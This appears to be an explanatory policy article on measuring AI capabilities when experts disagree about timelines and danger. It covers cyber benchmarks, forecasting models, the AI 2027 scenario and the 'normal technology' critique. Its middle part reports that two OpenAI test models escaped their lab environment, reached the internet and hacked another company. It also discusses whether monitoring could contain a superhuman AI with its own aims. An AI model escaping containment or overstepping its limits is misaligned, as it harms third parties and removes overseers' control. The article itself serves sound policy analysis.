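# Measuring AI capabilities to inform policy when experts disagree about timelines and danger

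## What is measured, what is forecast and what policymakers have to decide

Measuring AI capabilities means using tests and trials to find out what artificial intelligence systems can do. Governments and AI companies use the results to decide how strictly to regulate AI and when to hold a system back. They rely on these measurements partly because experts disagree about how soon much more powerful systems will come and how dangerous they will be.

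The US Congress now faces a decision of this kind. Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, has postponed training its next frontier model (the field's name for one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) until January 2027. It has also asked Congress to consider a wait, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a significantly more capable model is allowed to help improve later ones, according to *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026). Legislators will have trouble telling afterwards whether they chose well, because nothing bad would happen whether the wait worked or was never needed.

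Such choices are hard to time because AI abilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, calls this the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may entrench a measure that does no good, or does harm, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed in the meantime. Scientists advising the United Nations also warned, in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026, that once the evidence is clear, it may be too late to use it. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues conceded in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that no single annual report could keep up, and they began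 to publish updates between editions.

A picture of AI formed in 2023 is now out of date. The best models now work as agents, which carry out long series of steps on a computer with little supervision. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The length of task a system completes at a stated success rate is called its time horizon. Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's strongest model at the end of 2025, and the company has since released several stronger ones. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Claude Fable 5.2 and a METR report on the acceleration of AI research came out in the same week of November 2026.

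### From test to harm

A headline about what AI "can do" may be based on any of four kinds of fact: what a model achieves in a test, what it achieves when people use it for real work, how widely people use it that way, and what harm follows. Records of all four exist for AI that searches software for security flaws.

AI models' scores on cybersecurity tests have risen steeply. CyberGym, an academic benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems), tests whether models can find vulnerabilities in software. Language models found under 20% of them at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on "cyber ranges", mock company networks that a model must attack in many steps. In *Our evaluation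 of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), AISI judged that Anthropic model a step up from all earlier ones. A later version of the model completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. AISI makes clear that these networks are small and undefended, and that the model starts with access a real attacker would first have to gain. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had solved AISI's hardest range, which has no deliberately planted flaws, by 1 December.

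Real use has been slower and messier. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic used its models to look for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. By October 2026 the models had flagged over 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had checked about 6,000. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) shows that by 2 November the company had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches. The security firm VulnCheck, a persistent critic, found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Some of this criticism seems unfair, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco also use the model on their own software, and fixes they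 make quietly appear in no public count, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out. Still, the bottleneck is clearly the time people need to check and repair flaws, which CyberGym scores don't include.

The technique has spread far beyond one company. By mid-November, the public CVE catalogue of known flaws held between 97,000 and just over 100,000 entries for 2026, depending on who counts, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted search, yet Anthropic accounts for only 442 entries, about half a percent, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, is almost certain that easier discovery explains some of the rise in disclosed flaws, but leaves room for other causes.

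The figures on harm are harder to interpret. VulnCheck puts the share of flaws that attackers exploit at a steady 1.4% or so. Because the total number of flaws has doubled, a steady share means twice as many exploited flaws. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google's threat analysts counted an average of 18 newly exploited flaws a month from January to August 2026, up from 10.5 a month in 2025. However, 1.4% of 100,000 flaws a year is well over 100 a month, so the two firms must be counting different things. Neither firm's figures measure damage, such as money lost or hospitals offline.

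On 3 November experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with discovery, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) relates that the attackers were combining ready-made hacking software with cheap open models to exploit familiar weaknesses. CyberGym tests work on flaws in a program's code, but this harm came from attackers using AI to break into organisations that had left familiar weaknesses open, faster and more cheaply than before.

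Governments faced the evidence dilemma between April, when AISI published its test result, and September, when the rise in attacks began. Any government that waited for the attacks lost about five months of preparation, but keeping such models from everybody in April would also have kept them from the maintainers.

### Tests, scenarios and forecasts

Decision-makers have three main tools for anticipating harm. One is a capability evaluation, which tests what an AI system can do, as distinct from what it tends to do or what effects it has. It requires tasks, a scoring rule and sometimes a great deal of effort to draw out the model's best performance. Testers try better instructions, give the model software tools, allow it more computing time, or train it further. If they do too little of this, a low score may reflect their own work more than the model's limits. A model's capabilities can also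 change while its name stays the same. A newer version of Mythos Preview solved a previously unsolved AISI range, with no new release in between.

Scoring also involves choosing what success rate is high enough for a given use. A rate of 3 in 10 would be unacceptable in an accountant but may be plenty for an attacker who can retry easily. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

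Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. In a call for proposals in early 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, said that high scores should go with high performance in the real world, and low scores with poor performance. It also distinguished tests that can rule a risk out from tests that can rule it in. If a model fails at the easy early steps of an attack despite serious effort by the testers, it is reasonable to rule out the risk for now. Ruling it in requires a test that includes the hardest steps of a real attack, and Open Philanthropy thought the tests of the time fell short of that. Even a good evaluation covers only the model tested, so it gives a regulator little idea of what next year's model will do.

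Planners use scenarios, which are descriptions of how events might unfold, to test their plans. A scenario may or may not have a probability attached. Bengio and colleagues include four scenarios by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for the years to 2030, ranging from stagnation to accelerating progress. Sarma and colleagues compare the use of scenarios to defence planning, where officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first settling how likely one is. Scenarios can help planners spot a plan that would fail, but they can't show whether the events they describe will happen.

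Numerical forecasts of AI progress come from surveys of experts, prediction markets and models of trends in computing power. Once the forecast date has passed, anyone can check the forecasters' calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happened. Some forecasting platforms have a good record on short, well-specified questions. The record on the arrival of human-level AI is thin and not reassuring. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of a limited set of past predictions, in which forecasters tended to place human-level AI roughly 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they made the forecast. They also point out that an official can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a given measure would change the odds. They would like forecasters to answer conditional questions instead, such as how a timeline would shift under a particular policy.

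Policymakers considering the delay that Anthropic proposes could use an evaluation to measure how much of AI research a current model can do. They could use a scenario to test whether 90 days would be long enough for outside testers to finish, and a conditional forecast to estimate what the delay would change.

### How soon, and how dangerous

In this field, "timelines" are beliefs about when powerful AI will arrive. Beliefs about danger concern how likely serious harm is and how bad it would be. A person can consistently expect powerful AI soon or later, and in either case think the danger is high or low. In public debate, people tend to conflate the two kinds of belief, as if everyone who expects powerful AI soon must also fear it.

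| | Powerful AI within a few years | Powerful AI decades away |
|---|---|---|
| Danger high | Safeguards will not be ready in time, so even a short delay is worth a lot. | Control may take decades to work out, and weaker systems can do grave harm long before then. |
| Danger low or tolerable | The systems will be mostly controllable, and withholding them would be the bigger mistake. | AI will spread as earlier technologies did, and ordinary law can deal with harms as they appear. |

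Anthropic's request to Congress belongs in the top left cell. The top right cell is the least intuitive, but the attacks of autumn 2026 lend it some support because the attackers needed only cheap models that anyone could download. A jump in test scores may give someone a good reason to move from the right column to the left, but it gives much less reason to change rows unless the test bears on a specific harm.

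Two officials who accept the same forecast can also differ in their values, disagreeing about how much harm to tolerate, and no measurement will settle that. *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward* (Linford, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for broad access to AI. Someone could hold that view whatever timeline they expect.

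### What counts as AGI

Some of the disagreement over timelines disappears once people say what they are predicting. It is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most or all cognitive work, but definitions vary a good deal. Sarma and colleagues collect several in their review for the research organisation RAND (language models drafted most of the text, and the human researchers checked it). OpenAI's founding charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Under a stricter definition, AI must equal the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Another approach, borrowed from the psychology of intelligence, scores a model across ten mental abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% and the later GPT-5 scored 57%. "Transformative AI" is defined by economic or social change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution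 rather than by comparison with people.

Forecasts for similar-sounding milestones can differ by decades. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. Capability is reached when an AI system first has an ability, most likely inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people have built that ability into widely used products and ways of working. Societal transformation begins when the effects show up at scale, for example in productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the last. So a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

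The length of the gaps is also disputed. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across the sector, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. The ChatGPT figure measures users rather than productivity, which limits the comparison. One group with a capable enough model could do serious damage even before most firms have adopted AI, so RAND's researchers favour tying safety measures to capability and labour policy to observed economic change.

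How people define AGI affects their policy advice as well as their forecast dates. In RAND's 2024 policy exercises, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. But a shared definition would not end the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and see the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

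## The case for acting early because powerful AI may come soon

Some of the people closest to frontier AI want governments to act on forecasts because they think clear evidence of danger would come too late to be useful. They include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*; Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic; and more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies. They disagree about when powerful AI will arrive and how much to slow its development, but their reasoning is similar.

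### Why waiting might fail

The argument starts from trends in AI capabilities. Amodei observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from hardly being able to program to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies. The forecasters rely most on METR's time horizons. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo estimated that the horizon for coding tasks was doubling every 4 months, rather than every 5.5 as he had earlier assumed. At the faster rate, the horizon grows eightfold in a year, compared with about four and a half times at the slower rate.

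Progress could speed up further, because AI companies have begun to use AI for AI research. If each generation of models helps build the next one sooner, years of progress might fit into months, a scenario forecasters call an intelligence explosion. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration.

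Critics object that hospitals and courts take decades to adopt new tools. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the first users who matter are the AI companies themselves, which face little regulation and already use their newest models. An intelligence explosion could therefore go far inside one company before anyone outside noticed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the group's best-known critics, agree in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* that rapid, secret gains in AI capabilities would be dangerous.

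Institutions move slowly, as Amodei points out, and they have a lot to prepare for. Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI systems to behave as people intend, and Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training an AI that automates research, and maybe the model itself.

The lead-time argument is that a safeguard may take longer to build than the warning time allows. If a safeguard takes two years to build and the first unmistakable sign of danger comes one year before the damage, a government that waits for the sign will be a year late, however well it reacts. In *AI 2027*, it takes about a year to get from AI that does all the coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans. The argument is strongest for slow work, such as securing data centres against spies or negotiating a treaty. It is much weaker for a measure that a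 regulator could impose in a week, provided the regulator already has that power.

The AI Futures Project's favourite precedent is COVID-19. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. One extrapolated the growth in cases and expected a pandemic, while the other pointed out that most alarming predictions fail and that this one rested on unproven assumptions. The AI Futures Project thinks the second camp made a mistake that people are now repeating with AI. It concedes that some scares came to nothing, such as the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, but argues that being very unsure about a danger is no reason to act as though it were zero. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how much a government should spend on a danger whose probability nobody can estimate precisely.

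### What the insiders asked for

The employees made their case in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter dated 28 July. It opened with 1,134 signatures (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. The signatories wrote that competitive pressure keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

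The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped their lab environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter. By September, Amodei was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must actually slow down, not just have the option to, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Legislative proposals followed in November. The AI Futures Project now goes furthest of the three, calling for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement.

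These people see unreleased models and internal results that nobody else sees, which makes their judgment more useful to outsiders when the worry is about undisclosed progress. But they also have a stake in whether development slows. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company might well favor a slowdown that preserves its lead. This suspicion applies less to the letter than to Amodei, since people at several rival companies signed it, including some whose employers would presumably prefer to catch up first.

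### One path, told in detail

Kokotajlo and Alexander published *AI 2027* with Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others in April 2025. The scenario runs from unreliable AI agents in mid-2025 to a misaligned superintelligence by the end of 2027. It features OpenBrain, an invented American company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent, and includes figures for quantities such as revenue, computing power and benchmark scores.

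One detailed scenario can be more useful than several rough ones. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to come true, but that working a story out in detail produces specific hypotheses, which are useful even if any one of them is unlikely. A writer who describes events month by month must also say what causes each step. Readers can then reject a single link, such as the one from automated coding to automated research, and see how much of the story depends on it.

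Kokotajlo also uses the scenario to make forecasts. He writes down a concrete trajectory, waits, checks whether events are still roughly following it, and then stretches or shrinks the remaining timeline to match the speed so far.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to 75%, and by August 2026 gave a range of 70–90%. AI 2027 had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue exceeded the prediction of $18 billion, reaching about $20 billion. The title of the scenario's early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", was roughly accurate. In the mid-2026 chapter, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, but as far as the AI 2027 group could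 tell, nothing like this had happened.

That is a respectable record for a story this specific. The exact percentages deserve less trust, because the forecasters are grading their own predictions and the result depends on how they average. In February the possible averages ranged from 58% to 84%. A graph in the original also contained an error. Coding time horizons had grown at 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the group's model at the time. A speed score also can't show whether events went in a different direction from the forecast, and the mistake about China looks more like an error of direction than a delay.

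### How the dates have moved

The forecasters have changed their minds several times and have also changed which milestone they forecast. In their joint essay with the critics, strong AGI means AI that can do virtually everything humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper. An Automated Coder exists once an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists once a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI.

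| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Larsen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 | 2033 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 | – |

The forecast dates moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In November the group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The largest single reason was METR's report on Anthropic, which implied that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

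Others who take the danger seriously are more cautious about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be one or two years away but might also be considerably further off. Anthropic had made a bolder prediction, that it would arrive by early 2027, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged unlikely to come true.

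### From a trend to a date

Most of these dates come from the AI Futures Model, a simulation that first estimates when AI will automate coding. It then estimates how quickly AI will acquire research taste (the ability to choose promising experiments) and how much faster progress will become as a result.

The group's preferred version of the first stage uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a simplified version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. If *u* is today's uplift, *U* the uplift at which coding counts as automated, and *d* the doubling time in months, then

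months remaining = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)).

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's central guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a requirement of 20. These guesses imply about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028.

Some guesses in the formula affect the date more than others. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months. Shortening the doubling time to 3.6 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, brings the date forward to late 2027. But if today's uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound based on a METR study, the date moves to 2030. This uplift, or how much AI now helps programmers, ought to be the easiest of these numbers to measure, yet estimates in 2026 ranged from 1.04 to 4.

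The model can also start from time horizons or from AI companies' revenue. Time horizons are easier to measure, but nobody knows what length of task would correspond to full automation of coding, or whether any finite length would. In April Kokotajlo cut his estimate of that length from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6, a new AI system, had impressed him. By August all three starting points gave him nearly the same date, which he took as some reason for confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence because one person picked the parameters for all three. Lifland and colleagues admit that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

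Judgement also explains much of the gap between the two lead forecasters. Lifland told a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog that their biggest difference on automated coding is probably one of "vibes". Their differences about later stages depend more on how fast they expect AI's research taste to improve. Lifland also pushes dates back to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. This adjustment has helped before, and the group found one such mistake in 2026. The model had left out the time needed to retrain an AI system after each improvement in method, and including it slowed the later stages somewhat.

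METR's estimates then implied that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%. When the group kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The model had underestimated the acceleration, which offers little reassurance to anyone who fears short timelines. But its makers could not confidently explain the error, which is a reason to be cautious about the new dates too.

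The last stage rests on an assumption that the METR figures do not test. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that the figures concern only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything. They expect the need for data from outside the lab to slow that step. If they are right, the model's 2027 date could be correct for AI research but many years too early for everything else.

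### Precaution on any timeline

Some of the case for acting early does not depend on when powerful AI arrives. The AI Futures Project argues for short timelines, but it also asks what would follow if the crisis were 25, 50 or even 200 years away. It still favours some basic preparation, and compares AI with antibiotic resistance and climate change, where people now wish earlier generations had started sooner. It accepts that distant risks are harder to foresee, which makes precautions against them less valuable.

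A person who reasons this way may also tie caution to the state of safety work rather than to a date. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, has called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Christiano expects very rapid progress soon, but one could apply the same condition in 2027 or 2047.

The case then depends on the claim that the danger is high. The AI Futures Project's main argument for this claim is that ordinary security practice assumes some parties are certainly on one's side and that attackers have limited means. Those assumptions hold for a spam filter but would fail for an AI system far more capable than its overseers if it turned out to have aims of its own. The group thinks monitoring and restrictions would gain time with AI near the human level but would not contain AI beyond it. A capability trend cannot show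 whether such a system would have aims of its own, so a sceptic can accept every date in the table above and still reject the claim that the danger is high.

Delaying AI can also do harm. Amodei gives the example of his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Taking precautions regardless of when powerful AI might arrive is easiest to defend when they consist of research and preparation, which don't delay new medicines. A long pause could delay them, so justifying one requires a much stronger belief that AI is dangerous.

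### A vivid story, and a forecast that people act on

Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less probable. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has a chance of about 35%. Readers rarely do this multiplication. Putting a year in the title makes this problem worse, especially since the group considered 2027 plausible but earlier than its median forecast when the scenario appeared.

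Lifland replies that adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely. The group never claimed that its whole scenario was probable, and it has since publicly checked the scenario against events. This is a sound defence of the method, but it helps less when a minister remembers the story and forgets the caveat. The case for acting early requires only a fair chance that automated research will outpace safeguards by some route. Still, a single scenario can mislead planners into preparing for that scenario alone. Mowshowitz wants plans that would work if the decisive events came in 2027 and would still hold up if they came later.

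The other objection is that forecasts can change what they predict. A warning may lead people to slow AI development, which would make the forecast wrong. It may instead speed up the race it describes by convincing investors and rival governments that powerful AI is close. Karpf observes that Anthropic, while calling for a slower pace, has also told investors of a market worth $30 trillion.

People who hold the early-action view openly want the first effect. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, signed the employees' letter partly because it helps make the possible need for coordination common knowledge. Proponents have said less about the second effect, that forecasts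 feed the race. Their closest response is that the race is already on and no competitor will drop out on its own, which is more an argument for coordination than a denial of that effect.

The AI Futures Project addressed part of the problem in August 2026 by making its forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. This separates what AI could do from what governments will allow, and officials need to know both. It also makes the forecasts harder to score. Anthropic has already postponed its next big training run, and if several companies slow down next year and no Superhuman AI Researcher appears, nobody will be able to say whether the forecast was wrong.

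## The case for relying on observed effects because AI will spread gradually

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should respond to the effects AI has once people use it, rather than base restrictions on forecasts like the AI Futures Project's. They think governments will have time to respond because these effects will build up over decades.

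They use "normal" to cover technologies as large as electricity and the internet. In a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) puts AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution and adds, "We're not AI skeptics." Both expect AI's capabilities to keep growing. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or a scientific breakthrough, and they reject the picture of it as something like a new species that will remake society by itself.

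### Four stages, four speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to a changed society into four stages, each with its own obstacles. The examples below come from Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, which the World Bank hosts.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find a more capable method | Large language models | Hardware, cost, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas |
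| Innovation | Companies turn the method into products | AI code editors | Making a capable model reliable |
| Early adoption | People learn to use the products | Individuals creating simple apps | Habits, and the time it takes to learn |
| Adaptation | Organisations, professions and laws change | Extreme personalisation | Coordination between many parties, and slow institutions |

Turning a capable model into a reliable product can take decades. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and so collect better data, but this took over two decades because nobody could safely put thousands of half-trained cars on the road. In other jobs, much of what workers know isn't written down, so an AI system may have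 to learn it separately in each organisation.

Users also take time to adopt new AI capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, note that nearly a year after the first "thinking" models came out, hardly anyone was using these models, which reason at length before they answer. Use rose sharply only when ChatGPT began to switch to them automatically. Institutions can be slower still. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners rebuilt the whole layout around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

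A slow stage limits the whole process however fast the others become. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. Suppose discovery takes four years and trials take eight. An AI that made discovery instantaneous would cut the total from twelve years to eight, and a still better AI would cut it no further. The paper also asks whether regulators could make trials faster, for instance by accepting more testing in computer simulations.

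The argument doesn't depend on slow progress in AI research, though readers often assume it does. Interest in the essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025. This puzzled its authors, who don't think a weak new model is evidence for their position or that a breakthrough would be evidence against it.

The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the wrong users. The pair had reviewed about 50 uses of statistical prediction, such as software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and found that most still relied on decades-old techniques. The group argues that the most aggressive users set the pace. A hospital that buys a system for predicting sepsis needs meetings, a budget and training sessions, but a doctor can type a case into ChatGPT, and in one study 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. The group also thinks the self-driving example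 shows only how much data the AI of the time needed. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so no law of nature prevents faster learning. Gradual progress can also become very fast if it is exponential.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish trying AI from depending on it. By their figures, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for at most 3.5% of working hours. Both sides seem right about their own examples. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion has adopted AI, but a hospital that lets software decide on treatment has had to change its procedures and insurance, and probably persuade its lawyers. How much protection the slow stages of adoption offer depends on the danger. They should slow mass unemployment a good deal, but they do little against criminals such as the attackers of autumn 2026, who don't need institutional approval to use AI.

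### Why they distrust probabilities of catastrophe

Even if AI spreads slowly, an official may worry about a small chance of an enormous disaster. The usual way to weigh an outcome is to multiply its value by its probability. When the outcome is the loss of all humanity, even a 1% chance outweighs almost any opposing consideration.

Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has a usable value for *p*. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), they argue that a government which restricts people based on a number must be able to explain the number to people who doubt it. They know of only three ways to do so: pointing to past frequencies, deriving the number from a theory, or relying on the judgement of forecasters with a good record.

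Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have had accidents. Statisticians call this comparison group a reference class. Choosing one always involves some judgement, but a different choice might change a driver's estimated risk by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Reference classes are harder to choose for political events. The psychologist and forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent, belongs to broader classes such as withdrawals from international agreements. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these resolves the main unknowns, which are whether a superintelligence is possible and whether people would lose control of it.

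Astronomers can estimate how often asteroid impacts large enough to end civilisation occur, though nobody has observed one. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can extrapolate to large ones. AI researchers have no comparable relationship to extrapolate from. Some have estimated when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but the amount the brain uses is uncertain. Even a correct arrival date would not show whether the system would be dangerous.

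That leaves the judgement of forecasters, who disagree widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, AI experts and practised forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterwards, the highest quarter of the experts' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 were still at least 100 times the lowest quarter of the forecasters' estimates. Trusting whoever has the best record doesn't help much, because those records are based on questions about things like elections.

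It also can't reveal whether someone exaggerates very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. But only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and on those the error is never more than one percentage point. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome. It would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would have the better Brier score.

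They suspect the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also give an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to guess high.

This is a strong argument against treating 3% or 10% as a measured figure, but a much weaker one for doing less, since an official who leaves AI companies alone is also acting on a guess. The AI Futures Project, which drew the same lesson from COVID-19, objects to putting "speculative" risks in a separate category and then giving them low priority.

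One of Narayanan and Kapoor's two answers is political. They argue that in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction, but anyone who thinks governments have an equally strong duty to prevent disasters won't accept the argument.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay's other answer depends on its definition of speculative. It calls a risk speculative if the true risk may be zero and more research could show that. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. The essay counts a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI as speculative, but not nuclear war. On this definition, the right response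 to a speculative risk is to investigate it, which works well if the research settles the question before any harm occurs.

### Whether the science will be ready

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who thinks AI could cause human extinction, is more sympathetic to this position than most people who share that fear. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) compares science to a court, which throws out rumours about a defendant even when they are good evidence. Strict rules of evidence make science slow, but they let people with different starting assumptions agree on its findings. Cotra expects that a government that relaxed these rules would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write thoughtful AI regulations.

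Waiting for observed effects can be dangerous, however. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, probably about eighty years before scientists came close to a consensus. AI leaves much less time, and Cotra fears that the usual standards "have a serious chance of getting us killed". METR's research on programmers illustrates the problem. In its experiment, AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down a little. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with tools from later that year, the design no longer worked, because developers dropped out or switched tasks to avoid working without AI.

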